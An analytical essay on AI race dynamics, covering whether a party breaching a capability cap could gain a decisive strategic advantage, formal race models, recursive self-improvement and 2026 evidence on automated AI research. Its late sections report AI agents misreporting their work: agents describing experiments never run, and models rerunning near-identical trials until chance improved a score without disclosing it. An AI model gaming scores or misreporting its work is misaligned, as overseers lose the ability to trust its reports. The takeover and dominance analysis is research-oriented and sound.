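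The company's lead may be worth more to its country than to its shareholders. Patell and Guest expect that the US government might buy strategically important capabilities from AI companies or become more closely involved in running them. Foreign governments may also assume such ties exist when they don't. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman skill at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. So a company might breach a cap to raise its profits for a few quarters, and rival states might respond as though its government were seeking dominance.

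Other leads are decisive only if the holder uses them at once. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and one participant in the KatjaGrace discussion suggested that it could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities immediately and building more bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that its air defences might have stopped the bombers. The United States held back, and its monopoly ended. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of their interview, attributes this restraint to ethical, political and normative reasons.

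An AI lead could lapse in the same way, because a rival that the leader leaves alone may build powerful AI too. The lead is therefore worth less to a party that might hesitate to use it. If the breacher in the worked example had only an even chance of acting before its lead expired, and otherwise ended up no better off than after an ordinary failed breach, it would need about a 29 percent chance of getting the lead for the breach to be worthwhile.

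The value of a one-month lead depends on how much happens in a month. In Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expects superintelligence to bring "a decisive economic and military advantage". He thinks that in a rapid intelligence explosion, where AI systems speed up their own improvement, a lead of "mere months could be decisive" because it could separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones. But the leader also has to use the better system before its rival gets one. A month is too short to build a new kind of weapon in large numbers. It might be long enough to sabotage the rival's AI project, a use of a lead that Delaney mentions, which could extend the lead to a year.

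### Kokotajlo's argument from gradual progress

Many people have assumed that only a sudden jump by a single project could produce a decisive strategic advantage. If progress is continuous and many projects share in it, the others will be only slightly behind the leader and can band together against it. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, disputed this. The essay accepts Christiano's prediction that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and concludes that there is still at least a 30 percent chance that one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage if it chose to. The argument has four steps:

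1. Several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have taken over the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860.
2. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between 3 years and 0.3 years, or about four months, should confer the same power.
3. A project can get that far ahead without out-innovating everyone else combined. Each project can use all public innovations plus the ones it keeps to itself, so the project with the most secrets has the most to work with, and its lead tends to grow.
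4. The lead can survive long enough to matter. Leaks and spying will not speed up nearly as much as research, because people and institutions will remain much as they are, and rich backers can fund a project for years before it has to sell anything.

To compare states across time, Kokotajlo borrowed the Elo rating system from chess. A player rated D points above an opponent can expect to win with probability

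1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

so a 400-point gap means winning about 91 percent of the time. Kokotajlo guessed that the Germany of 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of around 1910. That is a huge advantage, but a one-in-eleven chance of losing is hardly negligible, so it would fall short of Delaney's definition. A 99 percent chance of winning takes a gap of about 800 points.

The most damaging objection is that the third step measures the lead in ideas, whereas the second step requires a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 90 ideas that its rival lacks. If the rival discovers 30 a year, it is three years behind. If research everywhere speeds up tenfold, the rival discovers 300 a year and is less than four months behind. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 900 secret ideas, and it would struggle to accumulate them if most of its progress came from research that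 everyone can use. The essay's author accepted this objection within months and withdrew the claim that leads would tend to lengthen.

Money is a problem for the fourth step. Kokotajlo's example of a patient project was DeepMind, which was then losing about a billion dollars a year, funded by its parent company. But in an economy growing many times faster than today's, competitors that sold their technology could reinvest the proceeds, and a backer that was rich one year might be relatively poor the next. A project could avoid this by selling access to its AI without revealing how it works, or by relying on a government that taxes the whole economy.

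The historical comparison is also loose, because a state 30 years ahead had the ships, factories and trained crews as well as the designs, while a company that far ahead in AI research would still operate in an ordinary country with ordinary factories.

Kokotajlo anticipated that other projects might form a coalition and cut the leader off. The essay argues that sharing AI research is harder than organizing an embargo, because the research depends on rare, talented people talking face to face. It also argues that a successful coalition would itself be a project with a decisive advantage. That may be true, but the advantage would then belong to the opponents of the party that breached the cap.

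The argument is stronger for a breach than for an ordinary race. The objection about shared progress depends on everyone continuing to advance, but under a cap the others have stopped, so the breacher makes nearly all the progress beyond the limit until the others find out. On Kokotajlo's figures, the breacher would need between four months and three years of such progress to get far enough ahead to dominate, depending on how fast AI was advancing.

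## Winner-take-all and shared prizes in models of AI races

A party that breaches a cap and gets months ahead gains a lot only if it goes on to finish first and finishing first is worth much more than finishing second. People often use "winner-take-all" for both conditions, but they are separate assumptions. The first depends on decisiveness, which is how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning, and the second on how unequally the prize is split. A lottery with a single jackpot is winner-take-all, yet someone who buys a few more tickets than everyone else will still probably lose. In a sprint where silver is worth nearly as much as gold, the fastest runner almost always wins but gains little.

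Suppose two parties would each have an even chance of winning a prize worth 100, but one breaches the cap and is slightly ahead when the race resumes. The table shows how much the breach adds to that party's expected payoff, before subtracting any costs.

| | A small lead wins 55% of the time | A small lead wins 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Runner-up gets 80 | 1 | 9 |
| Runner-up gets nothing | 5 | 45 |

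Each entry is the improvement in the odds multiplied by the gap between first and second place, as in RAND's formula. The gain is large only when both are large.

### Racing to the Precipice

Most formal models of AI races descend from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest performance builds the AI. The probability that the AI works equals that team's safety level, and if it doesn't work, it causes a disaster for everyone, so a winner with a safety level of 0.3 has a 70 percent chance of causing one.

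In the model, the best performer always wins, however small its margin, but the other teams can still benefit if the winner is safe. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − η. The number η, called enmity, ranges from just above 0, where a team hardly minds who wins, to 1, where a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader's safety level is Δ/η, up to a maximum of 1, where η is the fraction of the prize the loser forgoes. The laggard's safety level is (1 − η) times the leader's. The leader cuts safety just far enough that the laggard gains nothing by overtaking it. With a lead of 0.3 and η = 1, the leader's safety is 0.3. With the same lead and η = 0.5, it is 0.6, which lowers the chance of disaster from 70 to 40 percent. If the loser keeps at least 70 percent of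 the prize, a leader with this lead can be completely safe.

### Decisiveness and what rivals know

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept this structure but let luck affect the result. If two states have performance kᵢ and kⱼ, the first wins with probability

e^(mkᵢ) / (e^(mkᵢ) + e^(mkⱼ)),

where m is decisiveness. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. A performance lead of 0.1 wins about 55 percent of the time at m = 2 and 95 percent at m = 30. As m grows without limit, the model turns into that of Armstrong and colleagues.

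The risk of disaster rises with decisiveness (m) under most of the conditions that Emery-Xu and colleagues examined. When m is close to zero, both states choose full safety, even if they are bitter enemies, because cutting corners would barely improve their odds of winning. So a winner-take-all prize does not by itself produce a reckless race.

Decisiveness also affects what happens when rivals learn how capable the other is. Armstrong and colleagues had found that this knowledge makes a race between bitter rivals more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that states relax when they discover a wide gap between them, but cut safety drastically when they discover they are nearly level. In a simulation with enmity of 0.9, open information made the race more dangerous only when decisiveness, m, was above about 6, the level at which a party with a lead of 0.1 wins roughly 65 percent of the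 time. Inspectors enforcing a capability cap would reveal this kind of information, which could make a resumed race between level parties more dangerous.

Emery-Xu and colleagues draw part of their historical evidence from the atomic bomb, which they take as a case of rising decisiveness making states less careful. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium a bomb required ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, American work was secret and funding for development had soared. But the United States had entered the war by then, which would have encouraged speed and secrecy anyway.

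### The "suicide region"

David Tan's model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which first appeared in December 2025, takes both assumptions to the extreme. Two states decide when to deploy AGI worth V. Deploying costs I, and the AGI is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the state that deployed first gets most of the value and the follower gets a share S. If it is unsafe, each state loses D. The expected payoffs are

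leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The shared loss D cancels out, so a state prefers to lead once V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π). But it expects a net gain from deploying only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region" because each state there deploys at an expected loss to avoid being second.

An example with I = 10, D = 100 and π = 0.5 shows the effect of S. If the follower gets nothing, the region runs from V = 20 to V = 120. At V = 100, a leader expects to lose 10 and a follower expects to lose 50, so both rush. If the follower gets 40 percent, the region runs from V = 100 to V = 200, and a state facing a prize of 100 no longer has a reason to prefer leading. The region disappears when the follower's share reaches about 45 percent. With an even split, nobody wants to go first, since the leader would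 pay the cost of deployment and get no more than the follower.

Tan sets S close to zero because he believes, following Bostrom, that AGI would let its owner dominate every domain. He concludes that even a serious but survivable AI accident would not slow the race. That conclusion depends on the follower getting almost nothing, which the model does not establish. Tan proposes raising S through a windfall clause, an agreement that obliges the winner to share its gains. However, a state that dominated every domain could refuse to share them.

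### Lowering the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7

Roussel and colleagues treat the prize split as a variable, W, which runs from 0 to 1. A state that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − W, so W plays the same role as enmity. The 15 percent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers, applies only if the winner raced. Even under a "pause", one of the two states eventually builds superintelligence.

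The model has four possible outcomes, which the paper calls worlds: Preemption (both states race), Safe Harmony (both pause), Trust (either both racing or both pausing is stable) and Subversion (only the laggard races).

Which world the states are in depends largely on C, the cost of a catastrophe measured against a safe win worth 1. For two equally capable states, a mutual pause becomes stable when C exceeds

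W(1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) / 0.3 − 1,

and racing stops being stable when C exceeds

0.85W(e^(0.15/σ) − 1) / 0.3 − 1.

Here σ measures how noisy the race is. Between the two thresholds lies the world of Trust. The formulas give these values:

| W | σ | A mutual pause is stable above | Racing is no longer stable above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C = 1.59 | C = 8.86 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C = 0.81 | C = 5.91 |
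| 1 | 0.2 | C = 0.76 | C = 2.16 |

When W falls from 1 to 0.7, a catastrophe needs to be only about half as bad for a mutual pause to hold. This change most helps states that already trust each other. States that expect betrayal will keep racing unless a catastrophe would be nearly six times as bad as a safe win is good.

The last row shows that doubling the noise, σ, helps even more. One state always wins in the equations of Roussel and colleagues, so σ measures uncertainty about which state wins, although they describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built. It is the inverse of Emery-Xu's decisiveness. A state that races while an equal rival pauses wins 82 percent of the time when σ is 0.1 and 68 percent when σ is 0.2.

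A smaller W also helps when the states are unequal. If the leader would win 88 percent of the time when both states follow the same policy, the laggard can raise its own chance from 12 to 38 percent by racing while the leader pauses. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, this leads to Subversion when C is between 1.35 and 3.56. With W = 0.7, the range is 0.65 to 2.19, and above it both states pause.

An uneven split of the prize can still remove the temptation to break a pause. With σ at 0.1, equal states can sustain a pause at any positive C if the loser gets at least about 61 percent of what the winner gets. The threshold was about two thirds in RAND's worked example and is about 83 percent in the Tan example above. All three figures depend on illustrative numbers, but in each case the loser has to do fairly well.

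### Experiments with people and language models

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Participants recruited online played in pairs as rival companies, and the main analysis included 338 people. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so players could expect about nine rounds.

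Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each. Players earned between 0.6 and 2.4 points per round, so a loser would typically finish with fewer than 20. A winner or tied player could also lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the experimenters set at 10, 60 or 90 percent. The prize rule resembles the one in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), an earlier theoretical model in which an unsafe player facing a safe one gets the full prize and two safe players share it.

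This rule makes a player's payoff depend almost entirely on who wins the race. Over nine rounds against an opponent who always plays Safe, a player who also always plays Safe earns 59 points. A single Unsafe choice puts that player half a step ahead and raises the expected payoff to about 99, even when the maximum risk is 90 percent. If the players instead divided the 100 points in proportion to their progress, the same choice would yield about 56, so it would no longer be worth making.

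Both hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance failed. People chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The experimenters then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. If a player had just played Safe and the race was level, an Unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an Unsafe reply by a factor of about 1.8.

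Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often, as the paper's title suggests, but this result is weaker. It was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. If it holds up, the party most likely to break a cap may be one that fears it is losing, which fits the Subversion case.

Every pair played for the same prize under the same rule, so the experiment can't show whether sharing the prize would have made people more careful. The earlier research that Fernández Domingos and Han review suggests it might have, because people often take more risks in contests that are closer to winner-take-all.

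A month later, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same game with seven language models, again without varying the prize rule. Over the first five rounds, humans chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and 73 to 83 percent for Google's three Gemini models. Claude Opus 5 responded to risk much more sharply than humans did, choosing Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. In races among three to five copies of the same model, adding players had no consistent effect.

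These results are weak evidence of how a company or a state would behave. Pham and colleagues tested another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on its understanding of the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. The models' choices also depended heavily on their prompts. Changing a model's assigned character from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised its rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

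### What could justify each assumption

None of these models derives the runner-up's share of the prize. Tan sets the share near zero, the experimenters set the prize rule, and the others leave a number for the reader to fill in. Whether an AI race is winner-take-all therefore has to be argued on grounds outside the models, and these differ for states and companies.

The best argument for treating AI races between states as winner-take-all is that security is relative. If one state becomes able to coerce another, the second loses roughly what the first gains, and may end up worse off than if neither had built the technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races for powerful new technologies to cause sudden shifts of this kind, so they reject the usual picture of states bargaining over shares of a pie. They quote Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world",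 which is good evidence that some leaders believe this but not that it is true.

The case for a shared prize starts with the benefits that don't depend on being ahead. A state that comes second can still use new medicines and cheaper goods. *Against racing to AGI* argues that international cooperation could deliver most of the benefits expected from racing, at much smaller risk. AGI might also do less for the leader's military position than winner-take-all models imply. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether AGI would overturn the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive capabilities. If it mainly spread those capabilities, the leader would gain less power over its rivals and face more threats from others.

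States can also agree to split the prize differently. *IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) bases its proposal on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers offered civilian nuclear technology to states that promised not to build weapons. A similar bargain over AI would raise the value of coming second. Hostile states most need such a bargain but would find it hardest to reach, since each may mind its rival's success even when it receives a generous share itself.

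Among companies, winner-take-all looks most plausible if the best model can serve the whole market. Tan points out that training a leading model is very expensive, but producing each additional page of text or code costs almost nothing. A company with a clearly better product could then undercut everyone else. But companies whose models are a few months apart already sell them side by side, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms can earn more as they advance together. Courts and governments can also make a company share its winnings, which makes a windfall clause more credible between companies than between states.

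A large enough prize can lead companies into a harmful race however they expect to split it. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, Naudé and Dimitri (2018) found one limit on such races. When the winner takes all and every team must pay for its research, only the most competitive teams enter.

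*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an early draft of the 2023 article, suggests that a race is more decisive if developers can reach the goal by applying more computing power to known methods. If they still need a new idea, the laggard may find it first. A party that breaks a limit on computing power to run a proven method at larger scale should therefore gain a fairly predictable lead, while one that breaks a cap to search for a new method may gain nothing. The race would be more decisive still if AI research made leads grow by themselves.

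The parties may well disagree about whether the prize would be shared, and one that expects to share it must still account for a rival that doesn't. *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) models a dangerous contest among players who value winning differently. In equilibrium, they all take the same level of risk, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels are sustainable.

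## Whether a technical head start widens or closes

Most models of AI races take the size of a lead as given. But a three-month lead could matter more or less as development goes on, even if the follower always stays three months behind. It would matter more if progress sped up, because three months would then cover more progress. AI systems already do part of the research that produces better AI systems, so a party that breached a cap would also have better research tools than its rivals. Delaney thinks a small lead could grow rapidly once one group has automated AI research.

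### How AI research could feed on itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates two feedback loops. In one, the algorithms researchers already have directly affect how fast they find new ones. In the other, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and those systems speed up the search for algorithms. For example, if a developer finds a more efficient training method, the same chips produce a more capable system, which helps find the next improvement sooner.

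If this feedback made progress accelerate without additional chips, the result would be a software intelligence explosion. Whether that can happen depends largely on the returns to software research, which Eth and Davidson (2025) call r. This is the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software quality means roughly how much useful AI work a developer gets from a fixed amount of computing power, and cumulative effort is all the research done so far.

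Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling software quality doubles the amount of research they do in a month. Each doubling of quality then requires 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before it. If r is 2, that is 1.41 times as much, but the AI systems now work twice as fast, so they finish in about 71 percent (1.41/2) of the time the previous doubling took. If r is 0.5, they need four times as much research and take twice as long. If r is 1, each doubling takes the same time as the last. Above 1, each takes less time, so progress accelerates.

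| r | Months per doubling, if the first takes six |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24, 48 |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| 1.1 | 6, 5.6, 5.3, 5.0 |
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3.0, 2.1 |

An r barely above 1 would make little difference to a party hoping to profit from a few months' head start. With r at 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 20 months. That can't happen, because there is a limit to what a given kind of chip can do, however good the software is.

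For this reason, Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models not only r but also the distance to the limits of software and the initial speed-up when AI systems take over the research. The initial speed-up can matter a great deal by itself. Suppose software quality had been doubling every six months and automation made progress eight times faster, with no further acceleration. Before automation, a three-week lead would make the leader's software about 8 percent better than the follower's. Once both parties had automated their research, the same lead would make it nearly 90 percent better. With a three-month lead, the leader's software would go from 1.41 times the quality of the follower's to 16 times.

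Eth and Davidson argued that the returns could be high enough for progress to accelerate after full automation. Davidson and Houlden's more detailed model builds on that work, and both papers draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. The two papers are therefore not independent evidence that r exceeds 1.

### A three-month lead under three growth laws

Suppose the breacher reaches every level of capability three months before its rival, which follows the same path and gains no time by imitation or theft. The gap in capability between them then depends on how capability grows over time.

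| How capability grows | Leader's capability divided by follower's | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every six months | 2^(3/6) | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| As 1/(time remaining) | (m + 3)/m, with m months to go | 1.25 with 12 months to go | 4 with 1 month to go |
| As the square root of time | √(t/(t − 3)), in month t | 1.15 in month 12 | 1.03 in month 48 |

With steady doublings, a three-month lead keeps the leader 1.41 times as capable as the follower indefinitely. In the accelerating case, capability is inversely proportional to the time remaining until the formula gives an infinite value. When the leader has 12 months remaining, the follower has 15, so the leader is 1.25 times as capable. When the leader has one month remaining, the follower has four, so the leader is four times as capable. In the slowing case, the leader is still three months ahead in year four, but by then capability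 barely grows in three months.

In the simple model of automated research, steady doublings correspond to r = 1 and square-root growth to r = 1/3. When r is above 1, quality grows as (1/time remaining)^(r/(r − 1)), and the exponent r/(r − 1) is always greater than 1. When r is 2, the exponent is 2, so the ratios in the accelerating row become 1.56 and 16. The table therefore understates how fast a lead would widen near the end of such an explosion, if the explosion got that far before reaching the limits of software.

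A lead in AI capability does not by itself give an equal lead in power. If the leader gets four times as much AI work out of each chip, a rival with four times as many chips can do the same total amount of work. Four times as much AI work also does not give a state four times as many missiles, or a company four times as many customers.

Very fast progress would also leave rivals less time to respond. Delaney expects an intelligence explosion to be slow enough, especially in its early stages, for a rival to notice, since progress so far has been fairly steady. An explosion lasting a few months might give the leader a decisive advantage and still be visible from outside. The leader might never get far enough ahead for such an advantage if the explosion took many years.

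### Where the feedback could stall

Returns diminish partly because researchers try the easy improvements first, and later ones take more work. The parameter r already accounts for this, since a value below 1 means ideas get harder to find faster than AI systems get better at finding them.

People may also remain the slowest part of the process. If AI does 90 percent of the work on a project instantly and people do the other 10 percent at their old speed, the project goes only ten times faster, an example of Amdahl's law. Making the AI more efficient would not raise that limit, but reducing the human share to 1 percent would raise it to a hundred times.

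*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this distinction into a growth model. In the model, research consists of many necessary tasks, and doing more of one only partly makes up for a shortage of another. Better technology gives developers more AI research from each unit of computing power and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The gain from a breach therefore depends on which kind of progress it brings. More efficient AI labour is worth much less to the party if its own staff are still the bottleneck, while a system that could take over the remaining human tasks might be worth a great deal.

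That model leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments. Machine-learning researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works, and a thousand AI researchers with no computing power for experiments can only make suggestions. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily research labour can replace computing power. Suppose the two inputs are equally important and L and K are their amounts relative to today. Research output is then

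(½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

If automation multiplied research labour by 100 while the number of chips stayed the same, the effect would range from nothing to a very large increase:

| σ | Research output relative to today |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 |

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed that σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, was 1, then tested whether the data fitted a higher or lower value. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gave the first empirical estimates for leading AI developers, and its two models produced very different results. In the baseline model, labour and computing power are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not stop an intelligence explosion. The alternative model accounts for the increasing computing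 power needed for experiments at the scale of the largest models. Its σ is approximately zero, which means extra research labour achieves almost nothing without more chips.

The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only limited figures on wages and research computing, and they want randomized trials to get a better estimate. The disagreement is about whether methods that work on small models also work on large ones. If they usually do, AI systems doing research can test thousands of ideas with little compute. If they often don't, the systems have to wait for a few runs that use far more compute, though they could partly make up for this by choosing those runs better than people do.

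If large experiments are the bottleneck, a breacher's lead depends mostly on how many chips it already owns, since it could add few during a three-month head start. A party with fewer chips than its rivals would gain less from breaching, and might lose its lead soon after they resumed development. Limited energy, data or chips for training the final model could hold back progress in the same way.

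Testing in the real world is slower still, but it limits the uses of AI more than it limits AI research. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark note that more intelligence can't show what a drug does over decades of use. A leader might therefore be far ahead in software long before it had new medicines, factories or weapons.

Favaro and Clark are less worried about ideas running out. They argue that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. AI systems are already good at that kind of work. But Favaro and Clark also say that progress depends largely on how many experiments a developer can run and how quickly, which makes computing power more important.

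### What the leading laboratories measured in 2026

The companies' own figures show that AI has changed how researchers work, but are weaker evidence of how much it has sped up the research. According to Anthropic, its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. A typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, since it counts lines and not their value. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that the company's then-newest model let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because the evaluation group METR has found that developers can overestimate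 how much AI helps them.

Research would speed up by less than these figures. If writing code took up a third of a project's time and AI made that part eight times faster, the whole project would go only 1.4 times faster. Anthropic has already run into this problem, because people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

In September, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reported OpenAI's best-known figure, which is that its AI agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. But *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the figure measures how long agents run, divided into eight-hour days. An agent that spent all night on a useless experiment would raise it. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the report that contained the figure, OpenAI said that overall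 progress probably would not keep pace with such measures.

The same report announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its performance varies by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) summarized OpenAI's follow-up report in November. Without help, agents finished 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but they failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models.

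Tests of complete tasks give a better idea of what AI can do without people. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The program has unusual room for improvement, so real training runs would speed up far less.

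In a more open-ended trial, Anthropic asked agents to find ways for a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. People had chosen the problem and the scoring, but the agents designed every experiment. But the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. This difficulty makes large experiments a bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's alternative model.

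Anthropic also tested Claude's research judgment at 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice about what to do next. Claude was shown only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, rated the model's suggestion above the researcher's 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model five months earlier. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time.

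All these measures have been improving quickly. According to Anthropic, the length of the tasks that AI can reliably complete now doubles about every four months, down from every seven. A three-month lead therefore means handling tasks about 1.68 times as long as the follower can, up from about 1.35 times at the old rate. The trend does not prove that r exceeds 1, because companies have also been buying more chips. METR has trouble keeping its tests hard enough, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that the capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

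The most direct evidence of faster progress is that OpenAI's log-perplexity has fallen seven times as fast since early 2026, if that isn't an artefact of measurement. The loss curve alone cannot confirm Amodei's view that AI's own contribution is the main cause, since more computing power or a single good idea could also have made the loss fall faster.

### The sceptical reading

The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think such tests give a misleading picture of how close AI is to improving itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they take recursive self-improvement seriously and expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that most evaluations use tasks where success is easy to verify, and they see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. If AI progress depends on open-ended research,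 rapid gains on the tests are weak evidence of how soon that research will be automated.

In one experiment, an AI system tried to do the research for two machine-learning papers that were not yet public. One was about controlling a chatbot's personality and the other about detecting when a model's input data has changed. iFeng's Chinese report on the experiment, *智能的边界* (2026), names Peter Kirgis as the lead researcher. The system had six days and about $3,000 of model usage for each paper. Experts scored its papers 2 and 1 out of 6, which are clear rejections.

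The failures were mostly errors of judgment. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* article, says that the system, built on Claude Opus 4.8, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote a plausible literature review. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, failed to go back when its method didn't work and reviewed its own work too leniently. It also stopped after spending less than half of its model budget. Some experts told *Nature* that tighter controls around the model would fix part of this. Two papers are a very small sample, and Anthropic has released stronger models since.

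*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) reports similar results from a larger test in other sciences. Scientists at US national laboratories gave nine leading agents papers, each with an unpublished idea for a follow-up. None of the 135 papers the agents wrote met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agents had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agents' own records.

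In the test that bears most directly on a software intelligence explosion, the research group Epoch AI gave two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a better method for the later stages of training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch compared the results with a method that people had recently published and neither model had seen. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gains, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and neither was open about this in its write-up.

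Newer models that had probably seen the published method in their training data still could not fully match it. They had trouble both finding the idea and carrying it out. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, though they call recent progress "exceptionally fast".

Epoch's result does not fit neatly with the distinction that Kapoor and colleagues draw, because the task had a measurable score but lacked a quick check that used little computing power. An agent speeding up a small program can try hundreds of changes because it learns within seconds whether each one helped. An agent testing a training method has to wait for a run that uses a lot of computing power, and the result may be noise. Mathematics is at the other extreme, since a computer can check a proof. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI revealed in September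 that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. AI may therefore automate the parts of AI research with fast feedback well before the slower parts, which also use the most computing power.

The evidence so far suggests that a company that breached a cap today would run many more experiments during its head start than it could have a few years ago, but people would still have to choose the research directions and check the results. Its lead would probably behave more like a lead under steady, fairly fast doublings than like one in an explosion. The same three months could be worth far more later. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and the first developer to have one could use its head start to improve its software at a speed its rivals could not yet match. How far ahead it got would depend on how long its chips could keep up with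 the experiments that so many AI researchers would need to run.

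## Whether an economic head start becomes permanent

A breacher that ran short of chips could buy more with the income its better AI earned. Its lead might then keep growing even if AI never sped up AI research. Tobias Sytsma modelled this possibility in the RAND report that introduced the term "decisive economic advantage". The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and in both, AGI can do any job a person can.

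### Three gaps

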